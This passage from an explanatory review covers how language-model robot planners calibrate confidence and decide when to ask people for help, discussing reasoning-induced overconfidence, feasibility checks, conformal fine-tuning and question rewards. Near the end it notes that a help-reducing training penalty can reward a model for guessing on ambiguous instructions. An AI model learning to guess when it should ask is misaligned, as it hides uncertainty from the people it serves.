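| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11, 0.28 | 0.06, 0.21 |
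| Gemma-2-9B | 0.23, 0.24 | 0.17, 0.19 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21, 0.18 | 0.12, 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13, 0.11 | 0.07, 0.09 |

For the two OpenAI models, reasoning lowered the overall calibration error. But even they became more overconfident when their answers stayed the same.

Overconfidence doesn't necessarily lead to more help requests, because the conformal threshold depends on the order of the scores. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, a model gave 94% to a wrong answer after a coherent but mistaken argument, and over 99% to answers it reached by correct reasoning. If this pattern held, right options would score up to 6% when the model was wrong, and wrong options would score below 1% when it was right. A threshold of 3% could still separate these right options from the wrong ones.

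Reasoning can also make confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested this ranking in vision-language models that answered questions about images. On their measure, 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means a random one. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba. "Agreement" is the share of ten sampled answers that match the most common one.

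| Test | Answer probability, without and with reasoning | Agreement, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.71, 0.23 | 0.53, 0.26 |
| General knowledge | 0.53, 0.24 | 0.44, 0.48 |
| Expert-level exams | 0.45, 0.12 | 0.11, 0.43 |
| Visual mathematics | 0.43, 0.22 | 0.35, 0.68 |

Reasoning made answer probabilities a worse guide on all four tests, even though it made the model more accurate on the exams and in mathematics. It made agreement a better guide on three tests but a worse one for pet breeds, where it also lowered accuracy slightly. Welch and colleagues found the same trends in the other models they tested. A version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason had an even lower score for answer probability in mathematics, 0.01.

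Welch and colleagues traced much of the problem to the model repeating its answer while reasoning. For 3,900 general-knowledge questions where the model's reasoning mentioned its final answer, they hid those mentions and recalculated that answer's probability. The ranking score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 without reasoning. Hiding the same number of random words raised it only to 0.21. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so the length of the reasoning was not the cause.

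*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that more reasoning can increase overconfidence, though its evidence comes mainly from small models and puzzles designed to mislead them. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) tested models on questions they always got wrong. Switching from low to high reasoning raised calibration error by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 points for Anthropic's Claude. Because every answer was wrong, any rise in confidence increased the error, so this result doesn't show whether the models became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

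Reasoning may affect stated confidence differently. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that, on knowledge questions, models trained to reason stated their confidence more accurately than similar models without that training. One model without it, Qwen2.5-Instruct, stated about 85% or 95% confidence for more than 80% of its answers. But in the robot tests described earlier, a model that reasoned before stating its scores asked for clarification in nearly every case.

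None of these studies of overconfidence measured a robot's help rate. They mostly examined confidence in a single chosen answer, but a conformal planner also depends on the scores of the options the model didn't choose. Introspective planning may avoid some of the problem because its retrieved cases show the model how to conclude that several options are valid. The explanation then doesn't always commit the model to one option, as the scores for the two trays show.

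A designer could also have the model write several explanations and average the scores. Suppose two bowls are plausible, and seven of ten explanations support choosing the plastic one and three the metal one. If each explanation leads to a score of 0.98 for the bowl it supports and 0.02 for the other, a robot using a single explanation would usually look certain. Averaging all ten gives 0.69 for plastic and 0.31 for metal, so the robot would be more likely to ask for help. Writing ten explanations would take about ten times as much computation as writing one, though the model can write them in parallel.

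### Replications

No independent team appears to have repeated the introspective planning experiments, with GPT-4 or a newer model. Ivanova and colleagues partially replicated KnowNo by running it on the original kitchen data with GPT-3.5-Turbo. They found a help rate of 85%, compared with 86% in Ren and colleagues' test with GPT-3.5. The success rate was lower, at 79% compared with 87%, which they attribute to the different version of the model. On Ivanova and colleagues' own kitchen tasks, KnowNo's help rate was zero with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the reduction in unneeded requests that Liang and colleagues measured may not carry over to other kitchens either.

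## Do checks on feasibility and predicted outcomes sharpen the scores?

When Mullen and Manocha tested LAP on a real robot in 2024, checking options against the scene reduced help requests by a third at the same success rate. LAP lowers the score of any action that is impossible or unsafe, such as picking up an object that isn't there. A newer method, uncertainty-aware policy steering, predicts what each possible movement would achieve before scoring it, which also lets the robot detect that it lacks a skill. If either method wrongly lowers the scores of correct options, the conformal threshold falls to compensate, and the robot asks for help more often.

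### Multiplying a score by a feasibility value

SayCan, an earlier robot planner, also combined two kinds of evidence. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* explains, it ranked a skill highly only if the skill was relevant to the instruction and likely to succeed in the robot's current situation. Its estimates of success came from training, which is hard to do for every action a household might need, so Mullen and Manocha wanted a check that needed no training.

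LAP starts with the same letter scores as KnowNo and multiplies each one by a feasibility value between 0 and 1:

p(y) = p\*(y) · a(y)

Here p\*(y) is the letter score of option y, and a(y) is its feasibility value. Mullen and Manocha tested three ways to obtain this value:

- **Matching names.** Software checks whether every object named in the option is on the list of objects the robot has detected. The value is 1 if they all are and 0 otherwise.
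- **Using a vision model.** The model estimates how likely it is that each named object appears in the camera image, and LAP averages these probabilities. If a named object turns out to be in the same place as one already on the list, LAP sets the value to 0, because the planner has probably invented a second name for a single object.
- **Asking the language model.** The model reads the list of objects and one option, then judges whether the action is possible and safe. The value is the probability it gives to the answer "True".

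Suppose a person asks for "my coffee cup", and the robot has detected a mug, a water bottle and an apple. The language model may copy the person's wording and propose picking up a coffee cup, even though the list contains no such object. With invented scores and a threshold of 0.30, matching names has this effect:

| Option | Letter score | Feasibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the coffee cup | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
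| Pick up the mug | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Pick up the water bottle | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |
| An option not listed here | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |

With the letter scores alone, the robot would ask whether the person wanted the cup or the mug, although only one of them exists. After the check, only the mug reaches the threshold, so the robot fetches it.

Asking the language model whether an action is feasible can detect dangers that matching names misses, such as putting a metal bowl in a microwave when both are on the list. In KnowNo's microwave example, the plastic bowl scored 0.44 and the metal bowl 0.41, both above the threshold of 0.21. If the model gave them feasibility values of 0.95 and 0.05, multiplying the scores by these values would give 0.42 and 0.02, and the robot would use the plastic bowl without asking. A designer can also add other conditions to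 the prompt, such as an area that the robot must not leave.

### Results in simulation and on a real robot

Mullen and Manocha tested LAP with GPT-4 on the block-and-bowl and kitchen tasks from the KnowNo experiments. In simulation, they used the same prompt for all types of ambiguity, whereas Ren and colleagues chose worked examples to match each type. A single prompt is more realistic because the type of ambiguity in an instruction isn't known in advance.

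The robot in the kitchen tasks was a TurtleBot, which has wheels but no arm. It drove to the object it had chosen, and a person put the object in its basket. A trial counted as a success if the robot chose the right actions, stopped within a metre of the target and faced it.

| Test | Success rate compared | Help rate with KnowNo's scores | Help rate with LAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated blocks and bowls | 60% | 30.1% | 8.9% |
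| Kitchen tasks on the real robot | 70% | 63% | 42% |

The area under the success-help curve also rose, from 0.699 to 0.780 in simulation and from 0.67 to 0.72 on the robot.

The best check depended on the task. In simulation, matching names worked best. According to Mullen and Manocha, the vision model's graded values made the options harder to tell apart. Averaging may have contributed, because an impossible action involving one object that is certainly present and one that is certainly absent gets an average of 0.5 and keeps half its score.

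In the kitchen, multiplying the letter score by both the name-matching value and the language model's judgement worked best. Name matching removed invented objects, and the model's judgement helped most with unsafe instructions.

LAP reduced help requests more with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo than with GPT-4. When Mullen and Manocha used GPT-3.5-Turbo only for the feasibility question and kept the stronger models for the rest, the help rate rose by less than 4% on average. The feasibility check may therefore not need an expensive model.

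The Binary method described earlier, in which the model labels its own plan "certain" or "uncertain", had a success rate of 77% in simulation. At that success rate, it did nearly as well as LAP.

### What a swept threshold can show

Both curves came from trying many thresholds on the test scenarios rather than from conformal calibration, so the "KnowNo" in this comparison has KnowNo's scores but not its threshold rule or guarantee.

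This is still a reasonable way to compare scores, because it measures help at equal success. A conformal threshold is also a single cut-off, so it corresponds to one point on the same curve. If a designer calibrated both planners for 70% success, each should be near the point Mullen and Manocha compared, and LAP should keep most of its advantage. But their results don't show how closely a calibrated LAP planner would meet its target. The kitchen figures are also for 70% success, well below the 85% target in most of the other experiments, although Mullen and Manocha report similar reductions at most success rates.

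A more serious problem is that their help rate counts only sets with more than one option, while KnowNo also asks for help when the set is empty. Multiplying by a feasibility value can only lower a score, so at any given threshold LAP produces at least as many empty sets as the letter scores alone. At 70% success, up to 30% of scenarios could have had an empty set without adding to the help rate. If LAP had many more empty sets than KnowNo, its real advantage would be smaller than 21 percentage points.

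### The Bayesian version

*LBAP* (Mullen and Manocha, 2025), presented at the robotics conference IROS, revises the method. It uses Bayesian inference to adjust the planner's confidence for scene grounding (whether an option fits what is in the scene) and world knowledge. Mullen and Manocha again report over 33% less help at a 70% success rate on a real robot.

Bayesian inference starts with a probability for each option and updates it in the light of evidence. If e is the evidence about the scene, Bayes' rule gives

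P(y | e) = P(e | y) · P(y) / Σ P(e | y′) · P(y′)

P(y) is the probability that option y is right before the check, and P(e | y) is the probability of seeing evidence e if y is right. The sum runs over all the options. LAP's product has the same form as the numerator, with the letter score as P(y) and the feasibility value as P(e | y).

Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. In the coffee cup example, the products add up to 0.55, so the mug's score would rise from 0.40 to 0.73. Dividing keeps the order of the options within a scenario but, like temperature scaling, can change how they rank against options in other scenarios. If impossible options often take a large share of the total, dividing raises the correct options' scores in calibration, and therefore the threshold.

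Dividing can also hide a mistake. Suppose the robot's list says "white mug", so the software's exact-match search for "mug" fails. Both the cup and the mug then score 0, and the other options keep their scores of 0.08, 0.04 and 0.03. None reaches 0.30, so the set is empty and a robot that follows KnowNo's rule asks for help. After division, the water bottle would score 0.53 and the other two 0.27 and 0.20, so the robot would bring the bottle without asking.

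Bayes' rule also assumes that the evidence is new, but the language model's letter scores already take the list of objects into account, so some of the evidence may count twice. If the right action is unusual, the model may give it both a low letter score and a low feasibility value for that same reason.

### When the feasibility check is wrong

A name-matching check that never rejects a right option does not change the conformal threshold, because every right option in the calibration set keeps its score. The check removes impossible options from the sets, so most of the changes eliminate a help request. But if an impossible option was the only one in a set, the set becomes empty, and the robot asks for help instead of attempting something impossible.

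Wrongly rejecting right options lowers the threshold. With 400 calibration scenarios, an 85% promise and the safety margin described earlier, the threshold is the 44th-lowest score of a right option. Suppose the check wrongly gives 0 to 20 right options that used to score well. Those 20 are now the lowest scores, so the threshold becomes the 24th-lowest score among the other 380. More wrong options then reach the threshold, even in scenarios where the check made no mistake. If the check wrongly gives 0 to 44 right options, or 11%, the threshold itself is 0. Every option, even an impossible one, then enters the set, and the robot asks for help in every scenario.

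Graded values cause the same problem less abruptly. They do harm when they are low for some right options and high for some wrong ones, for example when the right object is partly hidden from the camera. An error that lowers every score by the same factor does no harm, because the order of the scores stays the same.

In most of their tests, Mullen and Manocha gave the planner a correct list of objects, so these tests don't show how often such errors would occur. In a test with 20 scenarios, a vision-language model called LLaVA wrote the list instead and invented objects in four of them. Matching names can't catch these errors, because an invented object is on the list. The separate vision model was very useful for screening them out. Mullen and Manocha name perception as the main limitation of their method. All of their tasks involved picking things up and putting them down.

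### Predicting what a movement would achieve

LAP judges the description of an action, and KnowNo assumes that a lower-level controller can carry out whichever action it chooses. A robot may understand an instruction perfectly and still be unable to follow it. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, by Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), addresses this by scoring movements that the robot's controller has actually proposed. The controller is a diffusion policy, a model that learned to generate movements from human demonstrations. For each stage of a task, the method works as follows:

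1. The controller proposes ten possible movements.
2. A world model, which has learned how camera images change as the robot moves, predicts the outcome of each one.
3. A vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in a sentence, such as "the cup is in the left bin".
4. Software merges descriptions that mean the same thing and adds the option "none of the above".
5. A vision-language model scores the options.

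The score is the weighted sum over possible meanings described earlier. It is factored because it separates what the person might want from what each movement would do.

Suppose a person says "put the cup in a bin" and means one of two bins, and the model considers both equally likely. For each meaning, it gives 0.96 to the matching bin and 0.02 each to the other bin and "none of the above". Averaging over the two meanings gives final scores of 0.49 for each bin and 0.02 for "none of the above". A model that scored the options directly might favour the left bin by 0.85 to 0.13 for no good reason.

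### Why the factored score led to fewer questions

The difference between 0.49 and 0.13 matters because of how Yuan and colleagues calibrate. Their nonconformity score for a whole task is

κ = 1 − min over stages i of ( min over valid options y of P(y | xᵢ) )

Here xᵢ is the scenario at stage i, and P(y | xᵢ) is the score of option y. The inner minimum takes the lowest-scoring valid option, so the guarantee covers every valid option. The outer minimum takes the stage, such as grasping or placing, where that score is lowest, so the guarantee holds throughout the task. In the example, κ is 0.51 with the factored scores and 0.87 with the direct ones.

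The calibration set had 80 scenarios, half of them ambiguous, and the target was 85%. The threshold is therefore the 12th-lowest of the 80 scores that this formula picks out. In nearly all the ambiguous scenarios, the lower-scoring of the two valid options scored between 0.3 and 0.5, so the threshold must lie in that range. In most clear scenarios on the real robot, the right option scored above 0.8, which left less than 0.2 for all the wrong options together, so none of them could reach the threshold. In the ambiguous scenarios, both valid options usually could.

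This is close to the ideal of two options for an ambiguous instruction and one otherwise. It also fits the results described earlier, in which the factored score met its coverage target while chain-of-thought scoring often led to questions in nearly every scenario. The chain-of-thought prompt required the model to reason about ambiguity before scoring, which may have led it to find ambiguity everywhere, so the comparison is not a test of step-by-step reasoning in general.

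Yuan and colleagues also tried token probabilities, which worked less well than the model's stated scores. The probabilities were often so much higher for one valid option that the other rarely entered the set. When the conformal threshold was low enough to include the other option, the robot asked more questions about clear instructions. With the factored score, token probabilities still gave good results on the real robot, though worse than stated scores. In simulation, no method based on token probabilities combined the desired coverage with few questions and small sets.

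### An ambiguous instruction or a missing skill?

The prediction set leads to one of three responses:

- If it contains a single movement, the robot carries it out.
- If it contains more than one option, the robot asks a question. It adds the answer to the instruction and scores the options again, until only one is left.
- If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to correct its movement by remote control.

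Suppose the person again asks for the cup to go in "a bin", but all ten proposed movements lead to the left one. The left bin and "none of the above" each score about 0.5, so the robot asks which bin the person means. If the answer is "the left one", the robot acts. If it is "the right one", only "none of the above" remains, and the robot asks for a physical correction. KnowNo's fifth option covers actions that the language model failed to list, not ones that the robot can't perform, so it doesn't make this distinction.

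Missing skills were common in these experiments. In 5 of the 20 clear test scenarios on the real robot, none of the ten movements placed the cup or block as instructed. Bad luck is unlikely to explain this, because the cup controller succeeded in 35% of clear trials on its own, and ten independent movements with that success rate would all fail only about 1% of the time. The failures seem to cluster in certain situations, so proposing more movements would probably not avoid many corrections.

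The table shows success rates for the cup task, with 20 trials for each type of instruction. Forewarn is an earlier method that also predicts and describes outcomes but always takes the model's top choice.

| Method | Clear instructions | Ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 35% | 35% |
| Forewarn, without calibration | 80% | 50% |
| Calibrated, with questions | 85% | 65% |
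| Calibrated, with questions, after learning from corrections | 90% | 80% |

Most of the improvement on clear instructions came from predicting outcomes. On ambiguous ones, calibration and asking questions added another 15 percentage points and reduced wrong actions from 40% of trials to 10%.

After each round of corrections, Yuan and colleagues trained a small additional model to adjust the controller's movements, then recalibrated the threshold. In the ambiguous trials, the share that ended with a justified request for physical help fell from 25% to zero, but wrong actions rose from 2 of the 20 trials to 4. With so few trials, the increase could be chance, but it shows that a drop in requests for help doesn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes.

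Yuan and colleagues also compared how much human effort different methods required. The figures below are the share of each task's time steps that needed a person. They counted a question as one step because it takes less effort than a correction.

| Task | Policy steering with questions | Person watches and steps in | Robot asks when its controllers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup in a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
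| Block in a hole | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Simulated nut on a peg | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

The method in the last column trains several controllers and asks for help when they propose different movements. Many of these requests are unnecessary because different movements can all succeed, as when there are several good ways to grasp a cup.

### Refusing instead of asking

A physical correction is useful only if the robot could learn the skill. If the task needs a tool the robot doesn't have, the sensible response is to refuse. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) sorts instructions into four types (clear, ambiguous, infeasible and unsafe) and chooses whether to carry them out, ask or refuse. It uses logistic regression, which learns from labelled examples how to weight each piece of evidence, instead of multiplying scores. The regression takes ten sampled judgements of the instruction and separate ratings of its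 ambiguity, infeasibility and risk, and outputs a probability for each type.

The planner then takes the action with the lowest expected cost, based on costs set by the operator. With Derner's default costs, if an instruction has a 20% chance of being clear and an 80% chance of being ambiguous, the robot asks a question. If the 80% is instead the chance that the instruction is infeasible, the robot refuses, because asking wouldn't give it a missing tool. A single measure of uncertainty would be the same in both cases.

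Derner tested three small language models on written instructions, without a physical robot. On household instructions, the planner's average penalty was 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for a direct prompt, a prompt that stated the penalties, and an agent with no such check. The planner carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. In two new types of workplace, without refitting, its penalty was significantly lower in only 9 of 18 comparisons, but never significantly higher.

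The graded ratings prevented a problem similar to the one with scores of only 0 and 1. When Derner used only the ten sampled judgements, which were often unanimous, two of the six model configurations never carried out a clear instruction. With the ratings added, this didn't happen on any test set. But this approach provides no conformal guarantee, and each decision requires 11 model responses instead of one.

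### When the predicted outcome is wrong

The effect of a wrong prediction depends on how the designer labels the calibration set. Suppose a movement would put the cup in the left bin, but the world model predicts the right bin. For the instruction "use the left bin", the vision-language model gives this movement a low score because the description mentions the wrong bin. If the designer carries out the movement and marks it as correct, the calibration set then contains a correct option with a low score. With 80 calibration scenarios and a target of 85%, 12 such errors are enough to set the threshold at one of these low scores. The robot then asks many more questions, including about movements the world model predicted correctly.

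Yuan and colleagues labelled the descriptions instead. A description that mentions the left bin counts as correct even if the movement would end at the right bin. The threshold stays high and the robot asks no extra questions, but it acts confidently and fails. The coverage guarantee applies only to choosing the right description, and it carries over to the finished task only if the predictions and descriptions are accurate.

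The cup task reached 85% success after the robot learned from corrections, but the block and nut tasks fell slightly short. Yuan and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the world model's difficulty simulating precise contact between objects.

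## Can a model be trained to need less help?

In 2023, Ren and colleagues tried and failed to fine-tune a language model to judge its own uncertainty better. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task. They hoped to improve Prompt Set and Binary, the two methods described earlier in which the model reports its own uncertainty. They used davinci, the most powerful version of GPT-3 that OpenAI let developers fine-tune. It answered the multiple-choice questions with very low accuracy and always overfitted, even with thousands of examples and a range of training settings. Ren and colleagues suspected that their scenarios were too complex and varied. They left training a model for better uncertainty, and then applying conformal prediction, to future work.

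*CoFineLLM*, which Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros released in November 2025, fine-tunes a planner to need less help in a simulated grid world, taking the conformal threshold into account during training. With a 95% target, the planner asked for help at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 100% before any fine-tuning.

### Penalising the strongest wrong option

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy, the average of −ln p over the training examples, where p is the score of the right option. Cross-entropy doesn't depend on how the remaining score is divided among the wrong options, but a conformal planner's behaviour does. Suppose the right option scores 0.60 and the threshold is 0.20. If one wrong option scores 0.30, the robot asks for help. If two wrong options score 0.18 and 0.17 instead, it acts, although the cross-entropy is the same.

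CoFineLLM adds a penalty to the cross-entropy:

loss = cross-entropy + λ · average of s · max(0, p_w − t)

Here t is the threshold 1 − q̂, and p_w is the highest score among the wrong options. The factor s is 1 if the right option's score reaches t and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

For example, a robot has to pick up a yellow ball that is one step to its left, so the right action is to turn left. With invented scores and a threshold of 0.20, the penalty works like this:

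| Turn left (right) | Go forward (strongest wrong option) | Penalty | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | asks |
| 0.60 | 0.18 | 0 | turns left |
| 0.15 | 0.70 | 0 | goes forward, wrongly |

In the last row, only the cross-entropy applies, because the penalty starts only when the right action is in the set. Training there focuses on raising the right action's score.

Penalising only the strongest wrong option is well suited to lowering the help rate, because once that option falls below the threshold, all the other wrong options do too, and the robot acts without asking for help. A penalty on set size would also reward cutting a set from five options to two, even though the robot would still have to ask.

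The penalty has a mild effect at λ = 0.1, the value used in the main experiment. In the first row, the cross-entropy is 0.51 and the weighted penalty adds 0.01. Training adjusts the raw number behind each score in proportion to the slope of the loss. For "go forward", the cross-entropy contributes a slope of 0.30 and the penalty adds 0.1 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.021, which makes the downward push about 7% stronger.

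### Why the threshold has to move during training

The threshold comes from the model's own scores, so it changes as the model learns. Suppose it rises from 0.02 to 0.20 during training, but the penalty still uses 0.02. Training would then penalize a wrong option that scores 0.10, even though that option could no longer make the robot ask for help. CoFineLLM therefore recomputes the threshold every ten training epochs from 400 calibration missions, using the lowest score that a correct action receives in each mission.

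The idea of simulating calibration during training comes from Stutz, Dvijotham and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers*. Their method for image classifiers, ConfTr, splits each small batch of training examples in half. It computes a threshold from one half and measures the size of the prediction sets in the other. An option is either in a set or out of it, so the set size changes in jumps and gives the training no slope to follow. ConfTr replaces this with a soft membership between 0 and 1:

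σ((p − t)/T), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

An option exactly at the threshold has a membership of 0.5, and the constant T controls how quickly membership rises above it. After training, Stutz and colleagues discard these thresholds and calibrate on separate data.

With the kind of score KnowNo uses and 99% coverage, ConfTr reduced the average set size by 2% to 19% on five image datasets. Some classifiers became 2% to 6% less accurate as their sets shrank, so the most accurate model doesn't always give the smallest sets.

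ConfTr needs large batches because it uses half of each batch to set the threshold. CoFineLLM trained on four examples at a time, and two are far too few to set a 95% threshold. *Direct Prediction Set Minimization via Bilevel Conformal Classifier Training* (2025) addresses this by learning the threshold alongside the model, and reports prediction sets 20% smaller than those from the best earlier training method. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Training with Provably Controllable Learning Bounds* (2025) avoids soft membership by giving more weight to examples in which the right answer ranks low. It reports sets 21% smaller than those from earlier conformal training. Both papers tested classifiers and measured set size, not help requests.

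### Why the earlier loss stalled

When Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros trained their planner with ConfTr's loss, it still kept all six possible actions in every prediction set and asked for help at every step. They attribute this to the pretrained model, which gave a high score to a wrong action in every validation question.

When a model is confidently wrong, a small adjustment to it hardly changes a loss based directly on scores. Suppose the right action scores 0.001 and a wrong one 0.999. Raising the right action's logit (the raw number that is converted into its score) by 0.1 lifts the score only to 0.0011, so its soft membership barely changes. The cross-entropy falls from 6.9 to 6.8, a change about a thousand times as large as the change in the score. CoFineLLM's loss includes the cross-entropy, so training can still improve a model that starts out confidently wrong.

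The comparison may be unfair to ConfTr. Stutz and colleagues also found it hard to train on scores between 0 and 1, so they used the scores' logarithms, which change much more when a score is near zero. CoFineLLM's experiment used the scores themselves. It also started ConfTr from the pretrained model, although a designer could first fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and then switch to ConfTr's loss.

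### Results in the grid world

The planner was Google's small model Gemma3-1B. It operated in a 6-by-6 grid containing keys, balls, boxes and doors, which the software described in text, such as "You see a yellow ball 1 step left". At each step, the model chose whether to turn left, turn right, go forward, or pick up, drop or toggle an object. The missions ranged from reaching an object to placing one object next to another.

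Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros used 4,000 missions for training, 400 for calibration and 400 for validation. They froze the original model and trained small additional components, starting with easy missions. Ordinary fine-tuning followed the same procedure with λ set to 0. In each run, they trained both models only once, for a 95% target. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Target | Help rate per step, ordinary and CoFineLLM | Missions planned without help, ordinary and CoFineLLM | Coverage, ordinary and CoFineLLM |
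|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7%, 1.0% | 76.3%, 92.2% | 96.1%, 97.0% |
| 90% | 7.2%, 4.4% | 60.0%, 70.3% | 97.3%, 97.6% |
| 95% | 12.7%, 9.7% | 41.2%, 49.8% | 98.7%, 98.7% |
| 96% | 14.4%, 13.3% | 37.8%, 38.3% | 98.8%, 99.0% |

At the 95% target, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the help rate by 87 percentage points, and adding the conformal penalty lowered it by another 3. The penalty had a larger effect on whole missions, raising the share planned without help by 8.6 points.

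Ordinary fine-tuning had a large effect partly because the pretrained model couldn't do the task. Its right actions scored so low that every action passed the threshold, as in the all-or-nothing case described earlier. A planner that already performs well, such as GPT-4 in the kitchen tests, would have less to gain from learning the task. Nobody has tested whether the conformal penalty would help such a planner more.

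The 9.7% help rate is also the best of three results on the same validation missions, so it is slightly optimistic. The rate was 10.1% with λ at 0.3 and 11.5% with λ at 0.5. All three weights did better than ordinary fine-tuning.

### Why the gain shrinks at higher targets

The penalty cut the help rate by 72% at the 85% target, 39% at 90%, 24% at 95% and 7% at 96%. The reduction was about 3 percentage points at targets up to 95% and about 1 point at 96%.

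The sharp drop just above the training target may occur because the penalty vanishes once a wrong option's score is below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.20 at a 95% target, and training lowers a wrong option's score from 0.30 to 0.19. The robot no longer asks for help. If the user then demands 96% and the threshold falls to 0.17, the wrong option passes again and the robot asks again. Training for a stricter target than the user needs might prevent this, but CoFineLLM reports no such test.

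The penalty helped more in a changed environment. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros tested the models, without retraining or recalibrating them, on 80 missions in a 3-by-5 grid containing traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. CoFineLLM's planner asked for help at 6.0% of steps, compared with 11.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. It planned 71.7% of missions without help, compared with 58.9%, and its coverage was 98.1%, compared with 95.1%. A wheeled robot with an arm also carried out some of the plans in a miniature town. The coverage is encouraging, but the conformal guarantee doesn't extend to this new environment.

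### More coverage than the user asked for

Both fine-tuned planners reached 98.7% coverage at a 95% target, so the comparison is fair. But both asked more questions than the target required. At the 85% target, coverage was 11 to 12 points above the target. With 400 calibration and 400 validation missions, chance alone would rarely cause a gap of more than about 5 points.

One possible cause is that a mission can have several correct plans. To face an object behind it, a robot can turn left twice or right twice. If the calibration data mark only one of these plans as correct, the threshold has to be low enough to keep that plan, even when the robot would have succeeded with the other one.

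This excess caution added more questions than the conformal penalty removed. With its target set to 85%, CoFineLLM's planner reached 97.0% coverage and asked for help at only 1.0% of steps. A user who wanted 95% success could have used that setting and been asked at 1.0% of steps instead of 9.7%. The designer would need to confirm the success rate on new missions, because the conformal guarantee at that setting is only 85%.

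### Does calibration need fresh data?

*CoFineLLM* allows for a different calibration set after training, but it describes only one set, which was already used during training to update the threshold. The conference version appeared in June 2026.

Reusing calibration data can make the threshold too strict for new missions, as noted earlier for introspective planning. If a model had memorised the calibration missions, it might score their right actions at 0.99, which would put the threshold near 0.99. A right action that scored 0.80 in a new mission would then be left out of the prediction set, and coverage could fall well below the target.

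CoFineLLM's procedure carries much less risk than this. The model never trains on the right actions in the calibration missions, and those missions affect it only through the threshold in the penalty. Coverage on validation missions is also high, so there is no sign of harm. Still, the standard proof doesn't cover a threshold computed from reused data, and using 400 fresh missions would remove the problem.

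In a newer method, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026, *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*) train a small predictor to estimate how far a robot's next movement will differ from an expert's. The robot asks the expert to take over when the estimate exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they try many candidates on complete tasks not used in training and keep those that pass a statistical test of the failure rate. From these, they choose the one with the fewest requests.

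With ten candidate thresholds and a 5% risk of approving a bad one, a candidate passes the test only if it fails at most six of 100 tasks, even though the tolerated failure rate is 15%. In simulation, the method raised average task success by 9 to 11 percentage points over a robot that used the same kind of stored demonstrations but never asked for help. Liu and colleagues also add the expert's corrections to the robot's stored demonstrations, so that it may need less help later.

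### Would a trained model still ask when it should?

CoFineLLM's missions have explicit goals, such as "put the yellow ball next to the red key", so nearly all the help requests it removed were unneeded in the sense used earlier. The experiment doesn't show how CoFineLLM would affect needed requests.

In principle, the penalty can reward guessing. Suppose an instruction fits two bowls equally well, so each is right half the time, and the threshold is 0.20. If the model scores both at 0.50, the robot asks and the penalty is always 0.30. If it scores them at 0.81 and 0.19, the robot guesses and the penalty is zero.

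The cross-entropy discourages guessing. Its average rises from 0.69 to 0.94 when the model favours one bowl, while the penalty at λ = 0.1 falls by only 0.03. Guessing would lower the total loss only if λ were above about 0.8. A designer therefore can't safely raise λ to reduce questions without checking ambiguous instructions separately.

### Rewarding well-judged questions

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its actions, so a designer can reward useful questions directly. Ramrakhya and colleagues used this method to train the simulated household robot described earlier, which identifies an object by asking yes-or-no questions. The robot earned rewards for completing the task, for reaching intermediate goals and for asking questions that narrowed down the possible objects. It lost reward for each question beyond a set limit and for each step it took.

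The robot trained with reinforcement learning asked more questions than a model fine-tuned on about 40,000 example runs. In unfamiliar rooms, it asked 2.6 times the minimum number of questions and succeeded in 89.8% of tasks, compared with 1.5 times the minimum and 48.2% for the fine-tuned model. Reinforcement learning also improved the efficiency score, which penalises both missing and surplus questions, from 46.9% to 63.2%. When rewarded only for task success, the robot learned nothing and completed no tasks.

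Ramrakhya and colleagues also trained robots with different question budgets, and those allowed more questions succeeded more often. Each new budget requires training another model, whereas a conformal planner can be adjusted by changing only its threshold.

Software agents often ask too few questions. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured information in programming and database tasks. On the database tasks, GPT-5.4 resolved only 23% of the gaps by asking. The team then trained the open model Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward based on the share of gaps it found.

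Leaving aside the final reward, a relevant question earns 0.3 and an irrelevant one loses 0.1, so asking raises the expected reward if the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. A designer who wanted fewer interruptions could raise the penalty to 0.3, which would raise this threshold to 50%. With the original reward, the model asked more relevant questions, found more of the gaps and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa, although the gains were smaller.

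The reward can also depend on the quality of each question. In *SpeakRL* (2025), a second language model judges the questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) instead uses a fixed model's probability for the right result. The reward is the natural logarithm of that probability after the person's answer divided by the probability before it. If an answer raises the probability of the right bowl from 0.50 to 1, the reward is ln 2, or 0.69. If the probability was already 0.95, the reward is only 0.05. This separates needed questions from needless ones without labels for each step, but it gives no signal when the model asks nothing, so the model has to try some questions before it can learn which ones to ask.

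## Why do help requests accumulate over long tasks?

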